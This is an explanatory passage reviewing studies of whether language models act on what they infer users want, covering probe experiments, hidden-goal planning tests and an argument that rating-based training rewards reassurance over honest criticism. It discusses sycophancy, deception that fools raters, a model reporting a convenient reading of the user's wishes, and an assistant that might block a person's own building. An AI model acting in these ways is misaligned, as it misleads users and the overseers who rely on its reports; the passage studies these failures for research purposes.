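Even if an assistant can infer what someone wants, it may not act accordingly. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied pairs of messages in which a person shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. In one message the sender is proud of it and wants recognition, and in the other they want blunt criticism. The two messages differ only in their opening.

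Kwon used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In all six models, the probe identified which response the sender wanted with an accuracy of 1.00, even for wordings that were not in its training data. A classifier given only the words in the message scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. The probe's accuracy was 0.87 to 0.95, compared with 0.65 from the words alone.

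Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it offered no feedback. The table also shows the effect of steering the model towards that wish with the technique Jeong and colleagues used to make a simulator act more like a user.

| Model | Replies that honoured the wish | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
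| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Three of the six models often ignored the wish. Qwen2.5-3B followed it 65% of the time. Explicitly telling the model what the person wanted raised that to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model took the vague instruction as permission to help.

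The models seem to have made the right inference but used it badly. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model treats it as a belief about the person. The steering results are better evidence that the information can affect behaviour, although steering was imprecise and, in the two smaller Qwen models, also removed most of the criticism that other senders had asked for. All six were small models released in 2023 or 2024, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B followed the wish 78% of the time, so the results are weak evidence of how often current assistants make this mistake.

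Some people who want recognition might also welcome a gentle suggestion. Kwon accepts this and doesn't claim that withholding feedback is always right.

### Goals hidden in a plan

Sikes and Sreedharan tested inference more directly. They used five standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and gave each simulated person between two and six goals. They hid some of the goals from the model and gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation. They gave the model the remaining goals, the real situation, the situation as the person imagined it, and the plan the person expected a robot to follow, and asked it to list all the person's goals.

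In one experiment, the models answered directly. In another, they first questioned a different language model, which knew the goals and played the person. The table shows how often two of the models found every hidden goal without adding any false ones. Their instructions in the two experiments differed only in whether they included the other model's answers.

| Problem | Gemma: direct | Gemma: after questions | Qwen: direct | Qwen: after questions |
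|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Snacks | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Deliveries | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot with blocks and somewhat with three other problems, but it made little overall difference to Qwen. After asking questions, both models were also more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. On average, Gemma added such goals in 17% of its answers when it answered directly and 33% when it asked first, and Qwen did so in 11% and 36%.

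Bad inference most likely explains the direct answers, because naming the goals was the whole task and no goal was easier to serve than another. The results after questions are harder to interpret. The model playing the person sometimes listed the goals outright, but at other times gave false information or said there were no further goals. As in the rent example, an unreliable answer may not be worth the trouble of asking.

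None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told it to. This is only weak evidence that models are reluctant to ask, since the instructions requested the list of goals and nobody was available to answer.

### Whether training rewards the wrong reading

Training could also encourage an assistant to ignore a correct inference. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains assistants on human ratings of their responses. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because it rewards a single reply that looks good immediately. It can also reward deception, because raters may mistake unhelpful work for good work.

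Such incentives are known to produce sycophancy, in which a model goes along with what a user believes even if it is false. Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is ready, and there is a 70% chance that they want a proper check and a 30% chance that they want reassurance. Raters score reassurance 0.9 in either case, but they score honest criticism 0.8 if the person wanted it and 0.3 if not, which averages 0.65. A model trained to maximise ratings will offer reassurance, however accurately it infers what the person wants. Over time, it might also learn the convenient reading and describe the person as wanting reassurance.

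Neither Kwon's results nor the hidden-goal tests show sycophancy. A sycophantic model would have praised the birdhouse, but the models in Kwon's study offered unwanted criticism. Training may have contributed to this criticism by teaching them that suggesting improvements is usually helpful. Kwon found the same information about the sender's wishes in two models that had not yet been trained as assistants, but did not test whether these two offered less feedback.

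A direct test for convenient readings would keep the request the same and change only how much work each goal takes. For example, researchers could give the assistant a fast tool for recalculating the report in one condition and a slow one in the other, without telling the user. If the assistant did less work with the slow tool but still said that the user probably wanted a recalculation, effort would have affected only its choice of action. If it also became more confident that the user wanted formatting, effort would have affected its belief, or at least the belief it reports. A probe like Kwon's could help distinguish a change in belief from a change in only what the assistant reports. None of these studies varied the assistant's workload in this way.

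Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games instead of on ratings. A simulated user would have a task that the assistant can't see, and a separate model would judge the result against the full description of that task. An assistant that fooled the user would still score badly, and one that asked a useful question would score well. They have not yet tried this with a language model. The assistant would depend on how realistic the simulated users and their goals are, and on whether the judge can recognise good work.

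The reward would have to cover the whole result, not just the assistant's share. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded an assistant only for its own blocks in one of their Minecraft experiments, which made it slightly more useful. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.
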